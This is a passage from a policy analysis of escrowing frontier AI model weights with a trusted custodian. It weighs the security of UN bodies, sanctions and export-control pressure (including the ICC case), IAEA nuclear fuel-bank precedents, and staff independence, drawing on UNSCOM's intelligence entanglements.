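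The staffing figures are more reliable. At least 16 organisations had dedicated security staff, although some had only one officer, occasionally part-time. In ten others, general technology staff handled security alongside other duties. Flores Callejas and colleagues describe the security function in four organisations as nascent at most. These gaps can also affect better-protected organisations, because many UN bodies share buildings, data centres or servers.

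Eleven organisations confirmed at least one major attack that affected their operations. Others did not tell the inspectors about such attacks, even though the attacks were on the public record. Nearly all the organisations rated the damage from past incidents as minor or insignificant. This did not reassure the inspectors, because the best attackers leave few traces and managers tend to treat an admitted breach as a failure. Because of their legal immunity, the organisations don't have to report incidents to national police or other authorities, and only about a third have ever done so.

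The inspectors called on every organisation to report to its governing body on its defences by the end of 2022, and proposed a trust fund for states to pay for shared protection. The Secretary-General referred their review to the General Assembly in June 2022, according to United Nations (2022). The UN's shared computing centre served about two thirds of the organisations in 2021 and now supports 90 partners, according to UNICC's *cybersecurity solutions*. That suggests wider use of common services, but the number of customers a supplier reports is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

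### Whether breached organisations are unfit to hold weights

The list of breaches doesn't establish that every international organisation is unfit to be trusted with a frontier model, though some may be.

The attackers targeted office networks, which thousands of people use every day for email, recruitment and case files, and which need internet access to be useful. A vault need not share any machines with these networks or connect to the internet. Disconnection does not guarantee security, as shown by Iran's nuclear programme, which RAND includes among the heavily defended targets that attackers have reached. Still, the theft of 42,000 job applications from a recruitment database is weak evidence of how well the same agency would guard a vault.

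Disclosed breaches are also a biased sample. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Red Cross appears in every survey of the subject partly because it disclosed its breach. Organisations that failed to detect a breach, or detected one and kept it secret, don't appear in the public record.

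Governments and companies have suffered severe breaches too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims, and adds that at least one of the most capable AI models of its time has leaked irreversibly. If nearly every large organisation has been breached, a depositor cannot choose between a UN agency, a government and a company just by asking whether each has had a breach.

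Conduct after a breach is better evidence. For a deposited model, the difference between the Red Cross's delay of one day and ICAO's of two years could matter greatly. If a thief takes a model that can find flaws in software, an early warning gives software makers time to look for those flaws first. An escrow agreement could require the custodian to tell the depositor and every beneficiary about a suspected theft within a day. If the custodian has legal immunity, the treaty or contract would have to include this duty, because national law may not impose it.

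The inspectors' findings on staff and money are more worrying than the breaches, because a new vault would by default draw on the same budgets and recruitment. States could avoid this by paying for the vault separately. Flores Callejas and colleagues note that the atomic energy agency and the UN's intellectual property agency already have special funds for large projects. An organisation whose only security officer works part-time would have to build the whole operation from nothing, and should probably not be on the shortlist.

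Expertise in defending against the most capable states is harder to obtain. An American AI company can turn to its own government for intelligence about attackers and help with vetting. An international custodian would have to rely on its host state or another friendly government, as the OPCW did in 2018. Host states have a legal duty to protect these organisations, and the inspectors report that the UN's lawyers read this as covering digital files as well as buildings. But a government that helps design a vault's defences also learns how to get past them. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

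## Pressure: how states can reach a custodian

A government can control a deposit without breaking into the vault. It can order the custodian to open the vault or keep it shut, or penalize disobedience so heavily that the custodian gives in.

Even an impartial custodian can be exposed to this kind of pressure. It may correctly decide that the release condition has occurred and announce its decision, but then fail to act because a court has forbidden the release or a bank has frozen the money for its guards. States can make a custodian less likely to favour one side by changing who appoints its decision-makers, but to reduce its exposure to pressure they have to examine where it is located, who supplies it, where it banks and how it pays its staff.

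Blocking a release is usually easier than forcing one, because a government can block it by stopping a single necessary step. To obtain the weights, it must get the staff to complete every step, or seize both the file and the key.

### The channels

The host state has the most direct power over a custodian. Its police can occupy the building, its courts can forbid a release, and its officials decide whether foreign staff get visas. A court may issue an injunction even if the host government wants no part in the dispute, because a private party can ask for one. If the custodian is an international organisation, treaties usually keep the host's police and courts away from its premises and files. But these treaties don't bind states that haven't joined them, or oblige any bank or software company to serve the organisation.

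Other states have to apply pressure from abroad, mostly through sanctions. When the US Treasury sanctions a person or organisation, American companies may no longer do business with them. Violations carry criminal penalties of twenty years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), an article on the news site Justice Info.

Sanctions can ruin an institution that no government has sanctioned. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes the collapse of Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent company. After the United States and Britain sanctioned the parent, other banks blocked the Dutch bank's accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. The bank went bankrupt in April 2022 while still solvent. A custodian that lost its bank accounts could keep the weights,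 but it would soon have trouble paying the people who guard them.

Dependence on foreign software can be just as dangerous, and governments other than the United States can exploit it. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft held 49.13%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required this, and Microsoft restored the service just before a hearing. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. Under EU guidance, services can count as "economic resources", which nobody may supply to a listed company, so a cautious supplier may suspend service before establishing whether it has to. A custodian whose door locks or payroll depended on a foreign cloud service could lose them in the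 same way. The case also suggests that a host state's courts can sometimes protect a custodian.

A custodian that only stores files can prepare for this by running the vault on software that works offline and keeping spare drives. A custodian that runs the model for beneficiaries is much more exposed because it continually needs replacement chips and technical support.

A government can also demand data from a custodian's supplier. Under the American CLOUD Act, the US government can compel an American provider to produce data it controls abroad, as Chavez explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). If a custodian rented storage from an American cloud company, such an order might cover weights stored in Europe. A provider without the decryption key could hand over only encrypted files. This risk should worry a French or Chinese depositor more than an American one, whose weights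 the US government can already pursue at home.

### The International Criminal Court

Few institutions have faced pressure through as many of these channels as the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court has a founding treaty, 125 member states and a sympathetic host country, the Netherlands. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's claim of jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states.

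On 6 February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, and lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain. Quell, whom Belshaw quotes on his blog, also reported that the court's American employees risked arrest if they travelled to the United States, and that some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court.

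Microsoft disputed the story about the email. It told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, though it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. That wording leaves open who disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision and that the court could switch its own users on and off (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

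If those reports are right, the court gave up one man's email to keep everyone else's, so it hardly matters who switched off the account. A supplier could put a custodian in the same position by threatening to stop serving the whole organisation unless it suspended the official who authorises releases.

By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven people at the International Criminal Court: its prosecutor, Karim Khan, his two deputies and eight judges. JURIST's *ICC prosecutor threatened to drop Netanyahu arrest warrant or face 'destruction'* (2025) relays a news report that a member of Netanyahu's legal team warned Khan, at a private meeting in The Hague, that he and the court would be destroyed unless the court withdrew its warrants for Israeli officials.

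The Associated Press headline saying that the sanctions had halted the court's work seems too strong. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted in the Justice Info article, said that investigations continued, though the prosecutor's office slowed down for the first few months while staff worked out what they were still allowed to do. American technology companies kept serving the court.

The court has since tried to reduce its dependence on them. It backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving it, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The Dutch government has been talking to suppliers to discourage them from doing more than the sanctions require. Office software is probably easier to replace than the systems from two other American companies in which the prosecutor's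 office keeps and analyses evidence, one of them under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022.

The court's own member states had made it more vulnerable. Herman von Hebel, who became its chief administrator in 2013, recalls that they insisted on zero budget growth, which he thought harmed the court's IT security. At the time, nobody was asking which country a supplier came from. A custodian with a similarly tight budget would struggle to pay for a second set of suppliers that it might never need.

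In 2026 the United States moved from targeting individuals to targeting the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. On 22 September Trump called on every member state to leave the court, and *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (Anderson, 2026) notes that some had recently quit. On 9 October the US government announced sanctions on the court as a whole. *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (AFP, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's promise to dismantle the court "piece by piece". The sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. Thorne had predicted that sanctions of this kind would bring the court to a halt.

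The members' response may matter even more to anyone designing an escrow, because pressure may change an institution's rules even when its staff hold firm. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, 2026) reported at the end of November that the members were deciding who should lead talks with Washington. They were not expected to agree on reforms, but several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". The members of an escrow agency could similarly protect it from sanctions by narrowing the release condition, and the custodian would then be following its rules when it withheld the weights.

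### Export law and the deposited copy

Sanctions apply to the custodian, while export controls apply to the weights wherever they go. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026 restricted three kinds of movement, which HEAL Security (2026) matches to the export regulations. Sending a model out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it on within a foreign country is a transfer.

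Suppose an American company deposits its weights in Geneva while such an order is in force. The deposit is an export and needs a licence. If the custodian later releases the weights, that is a re-export when the recipient is a French ministry and an in-country transfer when it is a Swiss hospital. Either release would also need permission unless the first licence expressly covered it. The letter also applied to "deemed" re-exports, which can occur when someone abroad reveals controlled technology to a citizen of a third country. A custodian with an international staff might therefore need permission before its engineers could test the deposit.

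Without such an order, the deposit would probably not need a licence if the vault were in a friendly country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Biden-era rule would have added a category for model weights to the export control list, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. American technology outside the list's specific categories can generally go abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries, to barred users or for prohibited uses.

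The US Commerce Department can restrict a single company's exports overnight with an "is informed" letter, which tells the company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before so broadly. Because the letters are private, a custodian might not know that a company had received one. The Trump administration's new framework for AI models, which was still unpublished in mid-October, may be another obstacle. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

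The June order was open to legal challenge, and at least one plaintiff sued. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether remote use of a model is an export, since the user sees only answers and never the weights. It also points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. These objections would do little to protect an escrow, because export law applies more clearly to a backup copy of the weights than to the online service that the copy is meant to replace. The essay accepts that access to the weights probably does count as releasing technology, and a secret deposit can't use the exception for software that is already widely available.

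Encryption might remove the need for the first licence. Under a 2016 provision, storing technology abroad is not an export if the file has end-to-end encryption of an approved standard, no third party can decrypt it, and the owner doesn't deliberately store it in Russia, China or certain other countries. But sending someone the key can require the same permission as sending the file. A company could perhaps store encrypted weights in a foreign vault without a licence as long as it kept the key, but the US government could then prevent a release by forbidding the company to send the key.

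A licence is no guarantee either, because under the rules Chavez quotes, the government can revoke one "in whole or in part, without notice". Revocation wouldn't bring the drive back from Geneva, but the custodian could lose its permission under American law to pass the weights on. A custodian could also seek an advance exemption by asking to join a list like the one that freed trusted partners from the June rule, but the Commerce Department could later remove it from the list.

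The United States claims authority over its technology wherever it goes, but a foreign custodian's own law may not require it to obey. The depositor does have to obey, and its lawyers would probably want a clause making every release subject to American export law. A beneficiary should refuse that clause, because it would make an American ban a valid reason to withhold the weights. But without the clause, the depositor might be accused of helping to plan an illegal export.

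### What possession changes

Chavez, who has worked on public policy for Google and Microsoft, concludes that only the US government can limit its own power to cut off allies. American companies must obey US government orders whatever their contracts promise, and a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models. He grants that precautions such as Microsoft's copy of its code in Switzerland can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide, and give a partner grounds to challenge it. But one customer, quoted by NL Times, said that the Swiss copy was no use to him and "doesn't change the geopolitical facts".

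Chavez therefore wants the United States to commit to cutting off trusted partners only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. Except in emergencies, it would first warn them and let them fix the problem. Essential services such as health care would keep running even in a full cutoff. He would write these limits first into export deals and later into law, because a president can revoke an executive promise quickly and would still have the power to cut partners off.

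He is right about online services, which an American company has to keep supplying every day. But once a copy of the weights has left the country, an order to stop supplying it comes too late, and the US government has to persuade or frighten a foreign institution into withholding it. That takes longer and is less certain to work. Anthropic switched its models off on the evening the letter arrived, whereas the ICC was still operating after nearly two years of sanctions on its officials.

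One of Chavez's own precedents supports this reply. In 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. Removing the ability is a better guarantee than promising not to use it. Delivering weights to a foreign vault is similar, because Washington needs to consent, or at least not object, only at the time of delivery, although the same is true of each later update.

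How much a deposit abroad protects a beneficiary depends on when the depositor's government objects. If it objects before delivery, the custodian has nothing to release. If it objects after delivery but before release, the beneficiary can get the last deposited version only from a custodian that has the key and is able and willing to defy that government. Once the beneficiary has the weights, the government can punish the beneficiary but can't take the model back. A deposit protects the beneficiary much better when the government doesn't object, for instance if the company goes bankrupt or restricts its service on its own initiative, as SpaceX did with Ukraine's use of Starlink. A deposit could also help under a broad ban that wasn't aimed at the beneficiary, if the government was willing to license the release.

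## International custody: the nuclear agency as a model

States can shield an international agency by treaty from the police and courts of its host country, an advantage few other custodians could match. The usual model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The precedent for escrow is the IAEA's role as a holder of nuclear material, which is much smaller than its better-known role of inspecting nuclear plants.

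President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations in December 1953. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the main aim was to shrink the nuclear powers' stockpiles of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, by having them hand some of it over to the agency. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, therefore gave it no right to refuse such material. The treaty required it to store and protect whatever it received, and to acquire the necessary buildings as soon as practicable.

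By 1958 the political climate had changed so much that the agency could not begin some of its main tasks. That September, Japan asked the agency for three tons of uranium for a research reactor. Canada provided the uranium for a token dollar and shipped it straight to Japan, so the agency was the supplier only on paper. Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought power reactors through the agency in much the same way, because they wanted some distance from the real supplier for political reasons.

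The agency became important as an inspector instead. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count and measure it to check that none has gone into weapons. The material stays with its owner. At the end of 1995, the agency was monitoring 45.1 tonnes of separated plutonium. If some had gone missing, the inspectors could have reported it, and the agency's board could have taken the matter to the UN Security Council. But the agency cannot release or withhold material it does not hold, so even an excellent inspection record is weak evidence that it would make a good custodian.

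### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which contains up to about 5% uranium-235. Importers have long worried about losing their supply. In 1978 the US Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports, which in effect meant renegotiating almost all existing American supply agreements. Several importing countries saw this as an American threat to break signed contracts. The IAEA set up a committee on assured supply, which began work in 1980, but Fischer found that it achieved little. By 1995 most countries could buy fuel without trouble, which made assured supply seem less urgent. Good open-weight models could have the same effect on escrow.

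The idea returned in 2006 for a different reason. The technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, wanted to give countries an alternative to building their own enrichment plants. With backing from the investor Warren Buffett, it pledged $50 million for a fuel reserve under IAEA control, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010). The pledge depended on governments adding $100 million and the IAEA's board approving the plan within two years.

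Both steps took longer than that, and NTI extended its deadline three times. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway pledged the rest of the money by March 2009, and the board approved the bank in December 2010 without a dissenting vote. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the agency expected $150 million to buy 60 to 80 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one typical power reactor.

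Some early supporters wanted recipients to give up enrichment in exchange for access to the bank. Many developing countries objected, and the plan the board approved preserves every member's right to enrich uranium. States would probably raise the same objection to an escrow offered in exchange for not building frontier AI. A state that has already accepted such a limit for its own safety would have less reason to object, because the deposit would make its existing promise easier to keep.

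By the time of the vote, only Kazakhstan had declared an interest in hosting the bank. The host agreement, the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), gives the agency ownership and legal possession of the uranium and makes the Kazakh authorities responsible for its safety and security. A licensed Kazakh operator runs the store. Kazakhstan pays for the electricity, heating and local staff, and charges the agency one euro a year. The agency may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment without taking over responsibility for security.

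Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium, and the country's export bans do not apply to it. State inspectors, the operator's staff and emergency crews may enter without the consent of the agency's Director General, but the operator must record and report every visit. The agency must send Kazakhstan a list of any goods at least 90 days before exporting them. If the agency must move the bank abroad because Kazakhstan broke the agreement, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

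Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needs its neighbours' cooperation to deliver the fuel. On the day the IAEA board approved the host agreement, it approved another with Russia to let the uranium cross Russian territory in both directions. Weights would be much easier to deliver. The host agreement already lets the agency send official communications in sealed bags with diplomatic protection, and a similar clause could cover an encrypted drive.

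An AI agency could divide the work in the same way: the agency would keep the decryption key and decide on release, and a host state would guard the encrypted file. But it could not safely copy every clause. The uranium bank holds at most 60 cylinders, each with about 1.5 tonnes of uranium when the bank is full, so an emergency crew could hardly carry one away. If the same crew entered a room where engineers were testing decrypted weights, it could steal them, and reporting the visit would not undo the theft. A 90-day wait for an export would also be too long for a beneficiary, since the cutoff of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

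### Who may draw on the bank

A country can draw on the bank only if its supply has failed and it cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. That rule excludes India, which has placed only some of its plants under safeguards. In the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, described the bank as a last resort for unforeseen, non-commercial disruptions. A buyer in a price dispute with its supplier would therefore probably not qualify.

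The Director General decides whether a state meets the criteria, and the state pays the market price. NTI regards the Director General as a neutral third party, but concedes that states the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may disagree. The criteria exclude any state with a safeguards issue before the board. That rule makes eligibility easy to check, but a state could lose access during an investigation that later clears it.

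Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wanted the staff to have more discretion and proposed refusing fuel wherever they judged there were signs of a possible proliferation concern. This would have denied fuel to a suspicious state whose case had not yet reached the board, but it would also have made the guarantee less certain for all other states. He also questioned why the draft criteria contained no requirements for nuclear safety and security.

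An AI agency would need some discretion even if it tried to follow fixed criteria. It is usually clear whether a service has stopped, but the parties could disagree about whether the beneficiary can get a comparable model elsewhere. For example, a freely downloadable Chinese model might match the lost one on most tests and still be unacceptable to the beneficiary's defence ministry. Unless the agreement settled in advance which substitutes count, the head of the agency would have to decide during the dispute.

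The bank opened in December 2019 and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the agency bought by open tender from the Kazakh company Kazatomprom and the French company Orano. The plant that stores the uranium has reported no requests for it, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The agency designed the bank for rare use, and its existence may reassure importers, so the lack of requests does not mean it has failed. But no Director General has had to release fuel over the objections of a powerful member.

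Russia set up a separate reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, on weaker terms for the buyer. Under the plan the IAEA described, when a country qualifies, the Director General asks Russia to deliver a batch to St Petersburg, so the buyer depends on Russia to hand over the fuel. In Kazakhstan the agency already owns the fuel, and the companies that sold it have no part in the decision to release it.

### The plutonium store that states never built

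Plutonium resembles frontier weights more closely than reactor fuel does. Its owners value it, other states fear its misuse, and a small amount can do great harm. Reactors produce it as they run, and chemical plants can separate it from the used fuel to make new fuel or weapons. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) calls separated plutonium an easy target for diversion and a terrorism concern.

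Article XII.A.5 of the Statute lets the IAEA require a state to deposit with it any plutonium beyond what the state needs for reactors it is running or building. The agency must return the plutonium promptly when the state requests it for such a use. However, this power covers only projects that the agency sponsors and arrangements in which states ask it to apply safeguards. Few of the agency's projects involved significant quantities of nuclear material, so a general store for the world's surplus needed a new agreement.

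The agency's Director General convened a group of experts in December 1978 to design an international plutonium store. The group worked on a single scheme for three years. In early 1982 some developing countries proposed a less restrictive alternative, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original, according to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983). The group sent all three schemes to the board without recommending any of them, and the store was never built.

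The dispute was over how restrictive the system should be, which probably meant mainly how freely an owner could get its plutonium back. An early article in the IAEA's bulletin had called for a system to regulate the release of plutonium for export and domestic use. If the agency had to return plutonium whenever an owner named a peaceful use, storage would have done little to prevent a state from building a bomb. But if the agency could question the stated use and refuse, a state with a legitimate reactor programme might have been denied its own fuel.

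The owners also had little to gain, since they would have given up control of a costly material mainly to reassure others. Turrentine, of the US arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that the remaining task was to find a mechanism that would attract the countries holding plutonium. Many countries also resented American policy on plutonium. Fischer says the policy could hardly avoid being discriminatory, because the nuclear powers would go on separating plutonium for their warheads. The IAEA's staff raised the idea of international storage again in the early 1990s but found that governments still lacked the will. The main holders later agreed only to publish how much plutonium they had.

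A company that deposits weights gives up less than a plutonium owner would have, because it can keep using its own copy. But the IAEA would have returned plutonium to the state that deposited it, whereas a weight custodian would give the model to someone else. A company therefore has even more reason than a plutonium owner to argue over the terms of release. It would be sensible to settle those terms before designing the vault.

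### Would the model work for weights?

The case for an AI agency as custodian starts with its membership. In 1956, during the Cold War, 81 states including both superpowers unanimously approved the IAEA's Statute. A body that both the United States and China had joined could claim, as no company could, the right to decide on the release of weights. But a large membership also brings in unrelated disputes. In September 1982, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the IAEA's members rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, walked out and did not return until February 1983. An AI agency would face a similar risk if the country that provided most of its funding was also home to most of its depositors.

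Supporters can also point to the IAEA's expert staff. The agency built a laboratory for its inspectors in the 1970s, and by the mid-1990s it was analysing about 1,500 samples a year. Its scientists can measure the enrichment of uranium in a cylinder without relying on the supplier's word. An AI agency would have the harder job of showing that a deposited model matched the one on sale, and it would have to compete with AI companies for people who could do this. It could perhaps borrow staff from national AI safety institutes, but they would still be employed by those institutes.

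The IAEA's experience of custody is a much weaker part of the case. It has owned its fuel reserve for about seven years, in a store that others guard, and has apparently never released any of it. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used directly in a bomb, so a thief would still have a great deal of work to do, whereas a stolen frontier model would be usable as soon as the thief had enough chips. The Kazakh bank is a useful precedent for the legal side of custody, such as ownership and immunity, but offers little evidence about guarding something as portable and immediately usable as model weights.

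The treaty is probably the best reason to choose an international agency. A treaty signed by the depositor's government could explicitly authorise deposits and releases in advance, whereas host immunity does not stop that government from forbidding them. Most American nuclear agreements required Washington's consent before a buyer could pass the material on to another country, so the United States often kept some control over the material after export. An AI treaty that kept such a rule would give the beneficiary little protection against an American cutoff. Even without the rule, the United States could still leave the treaty or break it, though that would be politically harder than sending a letter to a company.

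An agency would also have less control over weights after release than over fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a country that needs more has to apply again, and the agency can check again whether it qualifies. Once a country has a copy of the weights, it never has to come back. An AI agency could keep similar control by running the model itself or by supplying it in sealed hardware, if that becomes available. Copying does help beneficiaries, because one deposited model could serve any number of them, whereas the uranium bank holds roughly one reactor core and could run out if several countries lost their supply at once.

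The IAEA could spend its $150 million on uranium once and expect the stock to remain useful for years, but model weights soon lose their advantage over open models. An AI agency would therefore need regular deliveries and could not leave the depositor out of the arrangement as the IAEA left out its suppliers. Reactor fuel of the same grade is much the same whoever makes it, so the IAEA could replace a supplier by open tender. An AI agency could not replace an uncooperative depositor this way, because each frontier model comes from a single company.

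### Proposals for an AI agency

Current proposals mostly borrow from the IAEA's work as an inspector. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and also develop safety rules and monitor compliance. It would begin by testing frontier models, build on the existing network of national AI safety institutes, and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. Custody of models is not one of the plan's five phases.

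Belfield would enforce the rules through a separate agreement that allows only compliant countries to import the most advanced chips. Belfield favours the comparison with nuclear energy because training a frontier model takes scarce, expensive and highly visible equipment. This is a good argument for inspecting data centres, but it does not apply to the finished weights, which fit on a drive and leave no trace visible to a satellite.

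In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. A new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the cap. States under such a treaty might well want escrow, because the cap would limit their ability to replace a foreign model. Finke also mentions schemes in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. The model-locking plan described earlier would give an oversight body a similar power. These key-holders would protect other states by refusing to unlock a system, whereas an escrow custodian must be ready to unlock one.

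Belfield expects that building the proposed institutions may take "years or decades". The IAEA's Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, *Safe Handling and Storage of Plutonium*, 1998), less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. One reason for the speed may be that eight states, later twelve, drafted the text before the rest joined the negotiations. But the agency did not adopt its first inspection system until 1961. The uranium bank opened thirteen years after NTI's pledge, even though the IAEA already had a headquarters, a staff and treaty protection.

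A small group of states might set up an agency faster, particularly if they wanted only an office to hold keys and decide on release. They would still need a custodian while they negotiated. An interim contract could require that custodian to transfer the deposit to the agency once it opened. The depositor's government would have to approve the transfer at the outset, because it might later change its mind.

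## Independence of staff: the Iraq inspectors and later cases

Treaty immunity keeps the host's police out of an agency's building, but another government may already have someone on the staff. The engineers and guards are all citizens of some state, and many will want to return to work in their home countries. An employee could copy the weights for a government, warn it of an upcoming decision by the custodian, or stay home on the day of a release.

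### Whom the staff answer to

An international organisation's direct employees are international civil servants. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter defines their independence through duties on both staff and member states. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and must do nothing that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. Member states promise to respect that position and not to try to influence the staff.

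Article VII of the IAEA's Statute has a matching clause, with two additions that would suit a custodian. Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn in their jobs, and the word "staff" includes guards. That definition would not cover guards whom a host state supplies, as Kazakhstan does at the agency's fuel bank. Under the IAEA's staff regulations, every employee also swears not to accept instructions from any government.

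Organisations also borrow experts from governments. The government chooses the expert, keeps paying the salary, and takes the expert back at the end. UN officials call these experts "cost-free" because the organisation pays nothing for them. They can sign the same pledge as other staff, but their government still decides on their next promotion. It can also recall them early, which could leave a custodian unable to carry out a release.

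### How UNSCOM came to depend on spies

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) relied mostly on staff lent to it. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice.

UNSCOM never had its own intelligence section, according to Time. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew, and Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, counted at least forty other contributing countries. Russia's contribution included a senior KGB officer. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a satellite photo or a defector's tip.

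In 1995 a defecting Iraqi general explained how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The units that moved the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who monitored those frequencies to find the weapons would therefore also learn about Saddam's security.

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led some of the inspections, persuaded Israel to supply radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, and the recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman reported this in the Washington Post on 8 January 1999, in an article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. They add that Ekeus told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search might yield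 information useful for tracking Saddam.

In March 1998 the United States took over the listening. Agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic devices there, according to Time. The devices relayed Iraqi signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy. It excluded Ritter, partly because he had married a Russian. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent partial ones, and UNSCOM could not tell what the NSA had left out.

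A government that vets a custodian's staff could gain the same power over who sees what, so the custodian would need to keep the final decision on each appointment.

### What came out in 1999

UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. On 6 January 1999 two newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspectors to spy on Saddam's security forces. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) quoted Butler calling it "completely false" that he had handed such an operation to the Americans. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had "only rumours" of this, according to *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (United Nations, 1999).

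The State Department denied only that it had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this left open the possibility that a search for weapons had also served other American purposes. Within two days, US officials confirmed that it had, acknowledging that the United States had intercepted the coded radio traffic, passed UNSCOM the parts relevant to weapons and kept other material. They argued that UN resolutions directed member states to help the inspectors and that any extra information was a by-product.

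The two sides never agreed on why the United States took control. Ritter said that it had bullied its way in and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing by the time he resigned in August 1998. US officials said that portable scanners put inspectors' lives at risk, and that UNSCOM received everything relevant. It is unclear how far the intercepts guided the December bombing. Officials told Time that the recordings could have provided details on possible targets but had helped only moderately. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman denying that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone towards overthrowing the regime.

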